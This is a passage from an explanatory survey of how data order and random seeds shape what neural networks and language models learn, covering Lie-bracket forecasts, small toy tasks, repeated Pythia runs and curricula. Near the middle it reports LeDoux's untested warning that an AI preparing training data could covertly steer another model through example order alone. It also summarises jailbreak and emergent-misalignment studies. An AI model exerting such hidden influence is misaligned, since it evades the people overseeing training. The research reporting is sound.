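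At the highest learning rate, the standard error of the difference between the 25-run averages is about 0.0012, almost as large as the difference itself, so the sign counted as wrong may sometimes be correct. The 625 pairs aren't independent tests because they reuse the same 50 runs. Because these were ordinary fine-tuning runs, the variation also includes every effect of the shuffle, not just the one due to the optimizer's memory.

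Sweeney gives a formula for how many shuffles such a comparison needs. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the 5 percent significance level, a developer needs about 15.7 × (σ/Δ)² runs per recipe, where σ is the standard deviation between shuffles. For the three learning rates above, this is roughly 8, 65 and 170 runs per recipe.

### Predicting the better order

The two-step formula can also be used to choose an order in advance. Suppose a developer wants to train on A and B and then do well on a third kind of text, E. If g_E is the gradient of the loss on E, the two orders differ in that loss by approximately

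L_E(θ_AB) − L_E(θ_BA) ≈ η² g_E · (H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. A negative value means that training on A first should give a lower loss on the target. Sweeney improves the estimate by computing g_E at θ₀ − η(g_A + g_B), which is close to where both orders end. In the one-weight example with L_A as the target, the true difference in loss is 0.072. The estimate is 0.060 using the gradient at the starting point and 0.072 using the gradient at Sweeney's point.

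Sweeney tested this on text from 17 sources, including court opinions, patents, computer code and emails. For each trial, Sweeney computed the prediction once at the start, then trained a copy of the model in each order with the same batches. In 1,020 trials with Llama-3.2-1B and plain SGD, the prediction was right about which order was better 93.0 percent of the time after one step on each source, 81.5 percent after 20 steps on each, and 65.3 percent after 50. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The prediction describes the loss only near the starting weights, so it becomes less useful as training moves away from them.

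The same happened in post-training with another small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Accuracy fell from 98.1 percent after one step per source to 73.1 percent after 20 steps per source in supervised fine-tuning, and from 98.9 to 72.2 percent in preference tuning.

A simpler rule is to finish with the source whose gradient is most similar to the target's. In a smaller test on Llama-3.2-1B, this rule was right 77.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.6 percent for the bracket, so much of the benefit is available without the second derivatives that the bracket requires. The main Llama tests also trained only two blocks of weights in the model's final layer, and when Sweeney included eight layers, accuracy was 80.9 percent.

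Even when the better order can be predicted correctly, choosing it may have little effect on the loss. With one step per source at a learning rate of 0.001, the two orders differed by an average of 0.0003 in loss for Llama-3.2-1B. For SmolLM3, the difference was 0.026 at the same learning rate and 0.48 at three times that rate.

The prediction largely failed with AdamW. Its accuracy ranged from 46.7 to 57.1 percent for runs of 5 to 50 steps per source. This may be because the optimizer's running averages add an effect that the two-step formula leaves out. An experimental version that accounted for them reached 59.6 percent after 10 steps. Developers of language models commonly use AdamW or similar optimizers, so the method is currently of limited use to them.

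Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko ran a harder test, with rules they had fixed in advance. They calculated the bracket from one sample of each task, trained on a second, and measured the results on a third. A useful forecast should still be accurate when the samples differ, since a developer wants to know about a task as a whole rather than a few particular batches, but these forecasts were not. The median cosine between the predicted and actual gaps in weight space was 0.043, where 1 would mean that they pointed in the same direction and 0 that they were unrelated. When the prediction and the training used the same sample, the median was 0.9987. Forecasts of the change in loss were worse than always predicting no change.

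Only 47 of the 120 task pairs stayed within the range of learning rates that Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko had set, so the overall test was invalid by their own rules. They conclude that the formula describes particular steps very accurately but that their experiment gives no evidence that it can predict effects on new samples.

In *Commutator Memory*, Sweeney (2026) found that a coarser measure was more stable. For three language models, Sweeney used the bracket to list the 20 tokens whose predictions contribute most to the difference between orders. Lists calculated from separate batches, or from the actual difference between trained models, shared 82 to 99 percent of the original tokens. Lists calculated from random changes to the weights shared 35 to 49 percent.

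The order also left a detectable trace in the weights. Given two models trained on the same two sources in opposite orders, with one SGD step per source, Sweeney could tell which was which in 92 percent of cases across four models. The trace weakened with further training.

Most of this evidence comes from single-author papers. Sweeney wrote the three on optimizer memory, the choice of order and the trace in the weights, and Kwapong also worked alone. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko independently confirm the two-step formula, but their results are a reason to be cautious about using it for forecasting.

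### Predicting forgetting

Dherin (2023), in *Implicit biases in multitask and continual learning*, derived the Lie bracket as a "conflict term" in the mathematics of learning tasks in sequence, and suggested it might be related to catastrophic forgetting. Kwapong tested the idea on pictures of digits, clothing and everyday objects, dividing each collection into five tasks with two classes each. A network learned task A and then task B with plain SGD, taking roughly 370 to 470 steps on B. The networks had at most about 270,000 weights, so the results may not carry over to forgetting in fine-tuned language models.

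Forgetting in these experiments was almost the same thing as the effect of order. In the example with one weight, L_A is 0 after training on A and rises to 2 after training on B, so forgetting is 2. The opposite order ends with L_A at 0, so the final L_A also differs by 2 between the orders. Kwapong found rank correlations of 0.96 to 1.00 between forgetting and the effect of order, where 1 means that they rank the runs identically. Kwapong notes that the way the two are defined nearly guarantees this.

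Kwapong also tested whether the bracket could predict forgetting early and without A's data, which is harder. When training on A ended, Kwapong stored the gradient of A's loss and the 20 directions in which that loss curved most. Kwapong used these and B's data to calculate the size of the bracket during the first 20 steps on B, then compared it with the forgetting at the end. The benchmark was the penalty from elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a standard method for reducing forgetting. This penalty measures how far the weights have moved, counting movement more heavily for weights that mattered to the old task.

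| Images and network | Slow forgetting: bracket | Slow forgetting: EWC | Fast forgetting: bracket | Fast forgetting: EWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| Clothing | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Objects, with a pretrained image network | 0.76 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.84 |
| Objects, with a small network trained from scratch | −0.12 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.47 |

The numbers are rank correlations with forgetting. In the slow case, each task had its own outputs, and the networks in the top three rows lost only about 1 percentage point of accuracy on average. There the bracket correlated with forgetting clearly better than EWC did, even though it came from the first 5 percent of training on B. In the fast case, the tasks shared their outputs, and average losses in those rows ranged from 19 to 35 points. The weights quickly moved so far that the stored information about A no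 longer described the loss on A at the new weights.

The network in the bottom row had learned the old tasks to only 78 percent accuracy. In the slow case, A's gradient was still almost as large as B's when training on A ended, whereas in the other networks it was at most 7 percent as large. Training on B could therefore change A's loss substantially just by moving the weights up or down this remaining slope, an effect the bracket doesn't measure. When Kwapong used a pretrained network on the same images, so that the old tasks were well learned, the bracket predicted slow forgetting again.

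Predictions also became less reliable over longer sequences. When a network learned five tasks in a row and forgot slowly, the bracket's correlations were 0.58 for digits, 0.27 for clothing and 0.68 for objects with the pretrained network. A more direct estimate of the rise in the old task's loss, based on the same stored information, had higher correlations for digits (0.71) and clothing (0.57) but a lower one for objects (0.51).

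## Small tasks in which order decides what is learned

On small tasks, experimenters can test directly whether the effect of data order lasts through a whole training run, which the formulas for a few gradient steps can't show. This is possible because they can train a network to the end many times and know in advance which rules it might learn.

### Addition modulo 9973

*The Order Is The Message*, by independent researcher Jordan LeDoux, reports an especially large effect of order. LeDoux trained a small transformer, the design behind most current language models, to do addition modulo 9973, in which sums start again from 0 when they reach 9973, like hours on a clock. The training examples were 300,000 pairs of numbers drawn at random from about 99.5 million possible pairs, or 0.3 percent. LeDoux tested the network on a million others.

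Every run used the same training set of 300,000 pairs, and the network saw each pair once per epoch. The starting weights, AdamW settings and learning-rate schedule were also the same, so the runs differed only in the order of the pairs. Each run lasted 5,000 epochs, or stopped earlier if test accuracy reached 99.5 percent.

| Order | Arrangement of the pairs | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stride | By the first number's remainder after division by 99, then by the first number itself; the same in every epoch | 99.5% by epoch 487 |
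| Fixed random | One random shuffle, the same in every epoch | 99.5% by epoch 659 |
| Reshuffled | A new random shuffle in every epoch | 0.30% after 5,000 epochs |
| Sorted by answer | By the sum modulo 9973; the same in every epoch | 0.01% after 5,000 epochs |

The stride order begins with the pairs whose first number is 0, then 99, 198, 297 and so on. After the multiples of 99, it continues with 1, 100, 199 and so on.

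With the standard practice of reshuffling in every epoch, the network memorized its training pairs but didn't learn to add. With the pairs sorted by answer, it didn't even memorize them and did no better than guessing. LeDoux explains that each batch of 256 sorted pairs covered only eight or nine neighboring answers, and the next batch covered different ones, so successive updates worked against each other.

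LeDoux ran each of the two successful orders with six seeds, which changed both the starting weights and the training pairs. All six fixed-random runs learned the task within 700 epochs, as did five of the six stride runs. The sixth stride run stalled at 20 to 25 percent accuracy. LeDoux ran the other two orders only once each, because he was paying for the computing and considered their failure consistent with earlier research. In earlier studies with small primes, networks trained on reshuffled data needed roughly 25 to 35 percent of all pairs, so it is surprising that the fixed orders succeeded with 0.3 percent.

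### How the order shows up in the weights

The successful networks solved the task with angles. Suppose each number a sits on a circle at ka/9973 of a full turn, where the whole number k is the frequency. Adding the angles for a and b gives the angle for their sum. Starting again from 0 at 9973 makes no difference, because it removes exactly k full turns. The network can then give every possible answer c the score

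cos(2πk(a + b − c)/9973)

which is 1 for the correct answer and lower for all others. This is called a Fourier solution, after the mathematics of describing patterns as sums of waves.

With a single frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. At k = 101, an answer that is off by 99 scores 0.99987. At k = 3232, the same answer scores 0.87, so a network that adds up the scores for several frequencies can more easily separate it from the right answer.

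LeDoux measured how strongly each frequency appeared in the weights that represent the numbers. In the stride run, 101 was the strongest by the third epoch, and 202, 404 and 808 became prominent at epochs 21, 39 and 61. The number 101 is 9973/99 rounded to the nearest whole number. At this frequency, numbers 99 apart lie at almost the same angle, so the first numbers that follow one another in the stride order nearly coincide on the circle.

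Two checks support the claim that the base frequency comes from the order. When LeDoux changed the stride to 50 and 150 in short runs, the strongest frequencies were 199 and 66, as the same division predicts. The strongest frequency was also 101 for all six seeds, including the one that stalled. The fixed-random network instead started with 2205 and ended with 3234 as its strongest frequency.

The order therefore affected the weights in a predictable way. But the stride and fixed-random networks both answered 99.5 percent of the test pairs correctly, so they behaved almost identically despite their different weights. In *Same features, different encodings*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and Stapleton describe a similar case. On three small tasks, including modular addition, they made networks learn either steadily or by grokking. The networks learned the same features both ways, but how efficiently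 they encoded those features differed by up to a factor of ten.

### The claim of an information channel

LeDoux draws the much broader conclusion that order is an "information channel" separate from the content of the examples and active in every training run. To measure it, LeDoux trained copies of the network from the same checkpoint for one epoch on each of three new shuffles, then averaged their gradients. LeDoux counted the part of the original run's gradient that pointed in this average direction as content, and the rest as ordering. The ordering part made up 83 percent of the gradient's squared length for the stride order, 84 percent for the fixed-random order, 87 percent with reshuffling and 89 percent for the pairs sorted by answer.

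These shares are almost the same in the runs that succeeded and the runs that failed, so their size can't explain the difference in accuracy. LeDoux attributes the difference to direction. With reshuffling, the ordering part of the gradient points a different way in each epoch and mostly cancels out, while a fixed order keeps pushing the weights the same way. Sweeney points out that a large ordering share at each step doesn't necessarily mean that two orders of the same examples will produce very different results at the end.

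The success of the fixed-random order also depends on the task. LeDoux acknowledges that any fixed order of numbers modulo a prime contains frequencies that a network can use, and that thousands of frequencies work. The order helped the network settle on some of them, but the network still learned the rule of addition from the examples. On a task without this structure, a fixed order might push the weights consistently in a useless direction.

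Another possible cause is the makeup of the batches, because reordering the pairs also changed which of them shared a batch. In a fixed order, each pair shared its batch with the same pairs in every epoch. LeDoux treats batch makeup as part of the order and leaves separating its effect from that of batch sequence to future work. Keeping the batches fixed and shuffling only their sequence could separate the two. The two-step formula covers only the sequence of batches, so the accuracy result alone doesn't confirm that the formula describes the cause.

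The effect was also much smaller when data were plentiful, with order affecting how fast the network learned but not whether it did. LeDoux repeated the experiment modulo 97 with 2,500 of the 9,409 possible pairs and five seeds per order. Both fixed orders took an average of 230 epochs to learn the task, compared with 253 for reshuffling. LeDoux then cut weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step, to a tenth of its previous strength. The averages rose to 1,375 epochs for the stride order, 1,206 for the fixed-random order and 1,776 for reshuffling.

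LeDoux also warns that an AI system that prepares training data for another could influence it through the order of the examples alone, and that inspecting each example would not reveal this. The experiment didn't test this. LeDoux has released the code and data, but no independent replication seems to have appeared.

### Two rules for brackets

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether networks that agree on familiar inputs also agree on new ones. The networks had to label strings of brackets true or false. Two rules fit the training data perfectly. The equal-count rule labels a string true if it has as many opening as closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires every closing bracket to match an opening bracket before it.

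| String | Equal-count rule | Nesting rule | Kind of string |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | True | True | In training |
| `(()(` | False | False | In training |
| `())(` | True | False | Only in the final test |

In the last string, the third bracket has no earlier opening bracket to match.

Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers on the same 200,000 strings, using each string five times per network. All the networks reached at least 99 percent accuracy on new strings of the kinds used in training. The final test used 1,000 strings like `())(`, all of which satisfy the equal-count rule but break the nesting rule.

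Sixty-six networks followed the equal-count rule on every test string, and 28 followed the nesting rule on at least 90 percent of them. Many of the others were in between. No single-layer network learned nesting, while two-layer networks tended towards it. Weight decay made the results of different runs more alike.

For each combination of settings, Li and colleagues used five sets of starting weights and three shuffles of the data. Changing the shuffle affected the test results about as much as changing the starting weights. The results often varied by 10 percentage points or more, and the largest difference was over 90 points in each case. So a new shuffle of the same strings could switch a network from almost always using one rule to almost always using the other. For this task, knowing the dataset and the settings isn't enough to predict what a network does on unfamiliar inputs.

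Another 18 networks, all with one layer and no weight decay, used neither rule on the test strings and answered "true" if the first bracket was an opening one. They can't have relied on this shortcut for familiar strings, because it mislabels half of the false ones. Li and colleagues suspect that it was left over from early in training, since other one-layer networks seemed to use it before settling on the equal-count rule. Hebbar and Hubinger predicted that early shortcuts like this would survive when path dependence is high. Ordinary accuracy tests would have missed the shortcut, because it affected only unfamiliar strings.

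The rule a network had learned was also partly recognizable from its internal workings. Some two- and three-layer networks had a component that, on familiar strings, reliably distinguished the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones. Of these networks, 96 percent applied the nesting rule to most of the unfamiliar strings.

Li and colleagues found a similar split in 79 language models that turned English statements into questions. In the training sentences, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front gave the same question as moving the main clause's auxiliary. But for a statement such as "The dog that can swim will bark", moving the first auxiliary gives "Can the dog that swim will bark?", and moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Will the dog that can swim bark?" Some models tended to move the first auxiliary, and others the main clause's.

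### Training on half the data first

An older experiment shows that early training can make the final result worse, even if the early data are of the same kind as the rest. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, randomly split a set of labeled pictures into two halves. They trained a classifier on one half until it stopped improving, then continued on the whole set, which is called a warm start. For comparison, they trained other classifiers on the whole set from random starting weights. The table gives the accuracy of both kinds of classifier on new pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs.

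| Classifier and optimizer | Whole set from the start | Half first, then the whole set |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet (an image network), SGD | 56.2% | 51.7% |
| ResNet, Adam | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| Simple three-layer network, SGD | 39.0% | 37.4% |
| Simple three-layer network, Adam | 39.4% | 36.1% |
| Logistic regression, SGD | 40.5% | 39.6% |
| Logistic regression, Adam | 33.8% | 33.3% |

The warm-started networks fit the training pictures just as well but did worse on new ones. Logistic regression, which has a convex loss, was barely affected. The effect also depended on the pictures, and on photographs of house numbers the ResNet trained with Adam lost only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy.

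The warm-started classifiers trained on the first half more often, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of order. In one version, they went through that half 350 times alone and another 350 times with the rest. Still, extra training on good pictures would not normally be expected to lower the final accuracy, and even a few epochs on the first half did.

Some combinations of learning rate and batch size closed the gap. But training then took about as long as starting from scratch, and the final weights had little in common with those from the warm start, which suggests that the network had lost what it had learned in the first phase. Ash and Adams found a faster remedy, "shrink and perturb". Before the second phase, they multiplied every weight by a number between 0 and 1 and added a little random noise. After an ordinary warm start, the new pictures produced much larger gradients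 than the old ones, and shrinking and perturbing the weights made the gradients more equal.

Later researchers studied the problem as loss of plasticity, a network's declining ability to learn from new data. In experiments on image tasks, it tended to appear after long training on changing data, and earlier in smaller networks.

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, tested whether language models become worse at learning new data as training continues. Their models had 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting token embeddings. The models trained on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not one of the eight, and measured how quickly its loss fell. They reset the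 optimizer before each language, so running averages left over from earlier training could not explain any decline in learning speed.

All the models eventually became worse at learning Vietnamese. The two smallest began to decline right after the first cycle, and one with 83 million weights after the seventh. The largest at first improved by more than 1.5 percent. Larger models began to decline later, but the delay grew more slowly than the number of weights. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also found plasticity loss in models that trained on a constant mixture of languages, so extended training can cause it without any change of phase.

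Forgetting weakens the effect of early examples, while loss of plasticity makes it harder for a model to learn from late ones. Because these effects oppose each other, an example's position in training is not enough to tell how much it affected the finished model.

### From small tasks to large models

Small tasks may exaggerate the effect of order. LeDoux's fixed orders worked by repeating one sequence hundreds of times, whereas a language model is trained on most of its pretraining text only once or a few times. LeDoux also used so few examples that the standard method failed. Li and colleagues left out every string on which their two rules disagree, but a large collection of ordinary text would probably contain some examples that favor one rule over another. Li and colleagues also expect random variation to matter less in larger models, though not to disappear.

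Small tasks may also understate how much order matters. The bracket experiment compared only random shuffles, not separate training phases like those of a language model. LeDoux's experiment involved only one ability, but a large model learns many, perhaps at different times, and LeDoux expects each to be most sensitive to order while it is forming. Li and colleagues also knew which strings they could use to distinguish their two rules. Nobody has a list of all the rules a large model might have learned, so differences on unusual inputs could easily go unnoticed.

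Two experiments on language models show that order can have effects that general tests miss. *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training* (Pilchen, Fabre and colleagues, 2026) compared pretraining on text in date order with pretraining on shuffled text. The models did about equally well on tests of language understanding and common knowledge, but those trained in date order had more recent knowledge and were more precise about when facts held true. *Fresh in memory* fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on six similar datasets in a row, each about different named entities. A simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity could then distinguish entities learned early from those learned late with about 90 percent accuracy, and it also worked for entities outside its own training data.

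## Language models trained on the same text in a different shuffle

Developers rarely pretrain the same language model twice because it is expensive. Most of the evidence on the effects of reshuffling therefore comes from small models, and most of these experiments also change the starting weights.

### Fifty pretraining runs

The main public set of repeated runs is *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025). It has ten runs for each of five sizes of the open language model Pythia (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights). Runs of the same size use the same settings and the same 300-billion-token collection of English text, and each lasts 143,000 steps. The seed determines both the starting weights and the shuffle. Because the software shuffles whole documents, the training sequences differ too, so the runs differ in more than data order.

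Within each size, accuracy on multiple-choice tests was nearly the same for almost every seed. Simple classifiers could also detect grammar, topic and sentiment from the models' internal activity about equally well across seeds, and these abilities developed at similar training steps. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports similarly stable average scores for a larger model, with 3 billion weights. Three runs, again each with new starting weights and a new data order, averaged 54.0, 54.3 and 54.5, but they differed by 1.6 points on a grammar test.

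Individual answers varied much more than the averages. Van der Wal and colleagues measured how often two runs chose the same answer, using Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. κ settled at about 0.5. If chance agreement on a four-choice question is 25 percent, two runs with that κ give the same answer about 62 percent of the time. Some of the disagreement probably comes from questions that such small models can only guess at.

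In two of the fifty runs, both at 410 million weights (seeds 3 and 4), the loss suddenly spiked during training and the final accuracy was clearly lower. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) identifies the same two runs using only the models' predictions. Statistics of the weights began to look unusual long before the scores fell, but van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict the final performance reliably. Because each seed changes several things, these runs can't show whether the shuffle, the starting weights or a combination of the two caused the failures.

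Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the full predictions of five runs per size. For each position in a text, they calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two runs,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σₛ p(s) log [p(s) / q(s)]

where p(s) and q(s) are the probabilities the two models give to token s. It is zero if the predictions are identical.

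The runs became more alike between steps 16 and 256, while learning how common each token is. They then moved apart sharply until about step 2,000, as they began to use the context. All of them were still getting better at predicting text, but in different ways. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, but the smallest models ended training about as far apart as they had started.

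The runs agreed most on common words and on function words such as "the" and "of", and less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, the runs differed more at the end of training than at the start. A model's grammar may therefore be easier to predict from the dataset than what it writes about a rarely mentioned subject.

### Changing the weights and the order separately

Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, compared special PolyPythias runs at 160 million weights in which only the starting weights or only the data order changed. They defined the influence of a batch as the amount by which its update brings the weights closer to their final values θ*:

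influence = ‖θ* − θₜ‖² − ‖θ* − θₜ₊₁‖²

They used saved checkpoints to estimate a similar quantity for single examples, then looked at which subjects had the most and least influence at each stage. In the 160-million-weight models, science and computing texts made up a growing share of the least influential examples as training went on.

This pattern hardly changed across three runs that differed only in their starting weights. It was also similar across three runs that differed only in data order, although one deviated somewhat in its least influential examples. Nishida and colleagues suggest that order may contribute slightly more variation than the starting weights, but their evidence is one deviating run out of three, at a single small size. The measure also uses each run's own final weights as the target, so two runs can go through the same transitions and still produce models that behave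 differently.

Older studies of other networks disagree about whether the starting weights or the data order matters more. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) lists two studies that found the starting weights more important and one that found the order more important. A fourth found that changing a single bit in the starting weights produced as much variation as changing everything. Jordan repeated the fourth experiment and largely confirmed its result, though the result depended on the length of training. If training amplifies any tiny difference to the full amount of variation, the question of which factor contributes more may have no useful answer.

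Language models seem to be similarly sensitive. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) found that which harmful requests a safety-trained model refuses depends more on its particular pretraining run than on its data. Two runs didn't agree more closely when they shared only their data order or only their starting weights. Even when they shared both, along with the same data and settings, they were only slightly more alike, because small rounding differences between computations made the runs diverge.

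### The argument that the variation is harmless

In a paper first released as *Calibrated Chaos*, Jordan argues that most of the variation in accuracy between runs is noise from the test set. Jordan trained an image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10. The average accuracy was 94.42 percent, and the best run scored 1.4 percentage points higher than the worst. To check whether the higher-scoring networks were really better, Jordan split the 10,000 test images into two halves. The top quarter of runs on the first half scored only 0.02 points above average on the second.

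This is because the networks' errors on different pictures were almost independent. For example, 36.2 percent of the networks classified one picture correctly, and 60.7 percent classified another correctly. If the two results were independent, 0.362 × 0.607, or 21.97 percent, of the networks would be expected to get both right. The actual figure was 21.83 percent. Networks' scores therefore differ by chance, like the number of heads in repeated sets of coin tosses.

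Jordan used this to estimate how much the networks would differ on an unlimited supply of similar pictures. If errors were fully independent, the standard deviation between runs would have been 0.145 points, and the measured value was 0.149. Subtracting the first variance from the second leaves a real standard deviation of only about 0.033 points.

Jordan also proved that some variation on a finite test is unavoidable if the networks are well calibrated as a group. This means, for instance, that if 30 percent of the runs label certain pictures as cats, about 30 percent of those pictures really are cats. For a task with two classes and n test examples, the variance between runs is then approximately

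average error rate / 2n

With an error rate of 5 percent and 10,000 examples, the standard deviation is about 0.16 points, even if every run is equally good.

This explains how PolyPythias models can have stable averages and still disagree on individual questions. It also means a developer gains little by training many copies and keeping the one with the best score. But small differences can still mislead a developer comparing two nearly equal recipes, as in Sweeney's fine-tuning experiments.

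But two networks with equal accuracy can still behave differently. If each gets 5 percent of the pictures wrong, they may get different pictures wrong. For most purposes this doesn't matter, but it can when a few particular answers are important, such as whether a model helps with a dangerous request.

Jordan points out that the argument is also limited to test data that resemble the training data. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The real standard deviation between runs was more than seven times as large on sketches of the same kinds of object (0.257 points) as on new photographs (0.034 points).

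According to Jordan's mathematics, this larger figure means that errors on sketches are no longer independent, so a network that gets one sketch wrong is more likely to get others wrong. We would expect this if the runs had learned different general rules, like the bracket networks that agreed on familiar strings but gave opposite answers on unfamiliar ones, but Jordan considers the cause unknown.

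Instability during training is another exception. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT, an older language model from Google, 1,000 times each to recognize sentences with the same meaning. The real standard deviation was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger. Short training also increased variation among the CIFAR-10 networks, whose real standard deviation was 0.52 points after 4 passes through the data and 0.033 after 64. Language models repeat little of their training text, so the results for long training may not apply to them.

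### The same loss, but different results after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can reveal differences that ordinary tests miss. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. Each city was identified only by a code number, so the models had to learn the geography from the statements. Only the starting weights and the data order differed between runs.

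Yang and Park then taught every model a new task, which was to give the angle between two lines connecting four cities. In the fine-tuning examples, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all in the rest of the world. The test combined cities from both regions.

The pretraining losses were all within 5 percent of one another. The median model answered 89 percent of new questions of the familiar kind correctly, but accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7 to 50 percent. Pretraining loss poorly predicted which models would do well, and the 27 models with the lowest loss included only 2 of the 15 best. Changing the order of the fine-tuning data made much less difference than changing the pretraining run, except for models near the borderline.

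The good runs depended on the particular combination of starting weights and data order, not on either alone. Yang and Park took ten runs and combined the starting weights of each with the data orders of the others. A run's original score didn't predict how well its weights would do with another order, or how well its order would do with other weights.

The successful models seem to have formed a better internal map of the cities. When Yang and Park trained two poor models to imitate a good model's internal activity, the poor models' accuracy on mixed questions rose to 27 and 28 percent. Training them to imitate only its answers had no such effect. Two models can therefore give nearly the same answers after pretraining but differ in what they can learn next.

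The experiment used an artificial world, but the PolyPythias models show signs of the same effect. Yang and Park fine-tuned models from different seeds on invented facts, then asked questions that required combining two of them. Accuracy ranged from 21 to 32 percent at 160 million weights and from 30 to 54 percent at 410 million. The larger size includes the two failed runs, which may partly explain its wider range.

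### Broad misalignment with one seed but not another

Emergent misalignment is off-distribution behavior in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, gives harmful or deceptive answers on unrelated subjects. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) tested how reliably this happens in 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion weights.

Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned one copy of each model on 5,400 examples of insecure code and a second copy on secure code. Both copies then completed 240 neutral sentence openings, three times each, and another language model rated the completions from 0 (misaligned) to 10 (aligned). They counted a model as affected if its insecure-code copy scored significantly lower than its secure-code copy. They used two seeds for every model except one, which had results for only one seed.

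Eleven of the 12 models have results for both seeds. Of these, two were affected with both seeds, three with only one, and six with neither. In total, 7 of the 23 combinations of model and seed were affected, or 30 percent. The table gives the difference in average rating for the five affected models.

| Model | Seed 100 | Seed 200 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 (p < 0.001) | 4.42 (p < 0.001) |
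| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 (p < 0.001) | 1.21 (p < 0.001) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (p = 0.051) | 2.06 (p < 0.001) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (p = 0.205) | 2.29 (p = 0.010) |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (p = 0.192) | 1.00 (p < 0.001) |

The last three models are weaker evidence of seed dependence than the count suggests. In each, the insecure-code copy also scored lower with the seed that missed the threshold, and Llama-3.1-70B missed it only narrowly. For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the p-values imply standard errors of roughly 1.1 and 0.9, so the gap of 0.95 between its two seeds could easily be due to chance.

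The seeds differed more clearly in when the side effects appeared. With one seed, Llama-3.1-70B became less truthful around step 12, before it had made any measurable progress on the coding task. With the other, it had learned 93 percent of the task by the last checkpoint before its truthfulness declined significantly. A developer therefore could not assume that a safe stopping point in one run would be safe in the next.

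The training data still had a large effect. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 models became misaligned. The random choices may matter most when the data push a model only weakly towards a behavior.

None of this can be attributed to order alone, because Schreiber and Goldstein don't say what their seeds change. They trained adapters, which usually start from partly random weights, so a new seed may have changed those weights, the shuffle or both. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the seed sets both, but in *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), the developers' software didn't pass the seed to the shuffling step, so all three runs in each group used the same order and only the other random choices changed.

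## Sorting pretraining text by difficulty or quality

The repeated pretraining runs compared one random shuffle with another. Developers can also sort text, usually from easy to hard or from low to high quality, which is a harder test of the idea that order doesn't matter.

### Building a curriculum

Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, describe a curriculum by three choices. A scoring function gives every example a number, typically a measure of its difficulty. A sorting rule puts either the low or the high scores first. A pacing function sets how many examples from the front of the sorted list are in use at each step, and the algorithm draws its batches at random from those examples.

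Suppose a curriculum for 1,000 examples starts with the easiest 200, adds harder ones at a steady rate, and uses all 1,000 by the halfway point of training. The easiest examples then appear about three times as often as the hardest, so the curriculum has changed the dataset as well as the order. To change only the order, an experimenter can sort all the examples and go through them once.

In the early 1990s, Jeffrey Elman trained small networks on English sentences in phases, with more complex sentences in each phase. Yoshua Bengio and three colleagues set out the general method in *Curriculum Learning* (2009). Later studies had conflicting results on whether it helped, and some found that starting with hard examples worked just as well. Wu and colleagues tested the method by training more than 25,000 image classifiers. On clean photographs, with training equivalent to 100 passes through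 the data, they tried 180 schedules for introducing examples (pacing functions), with easy examples first, hard examples first and a random order. None of these was significantly better than ordinary training once they gave ordinary training equally many attempts.

Starting with easy examples did help when training was cut to a tenth of its length or less, a setting meant partly to imitate language model training. It also helped when 20 to 80 percent of the labels were scrambled. But at 20 and 60 percent, the best pacing functions never added the mislabeled pictures to training, so the benefit came from leaving out bad data. A poorly tuned optimizer can also make a curriculum look useful. *Curriculum Learning with Adam* (2023) reports that with proper settings, the Adam optimizer did equally well or better without a curriculum.

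### Sorting by difficulty

In *Beyond Random Sampling*, Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 language models on up to 100 billion tokens. Their main models had 0.5 billion weights and trained on 10 billion tokens of English web text at a constant learning rate. They scored the models by average accuracy on eight tests of common sense, language, reading and knowledge.

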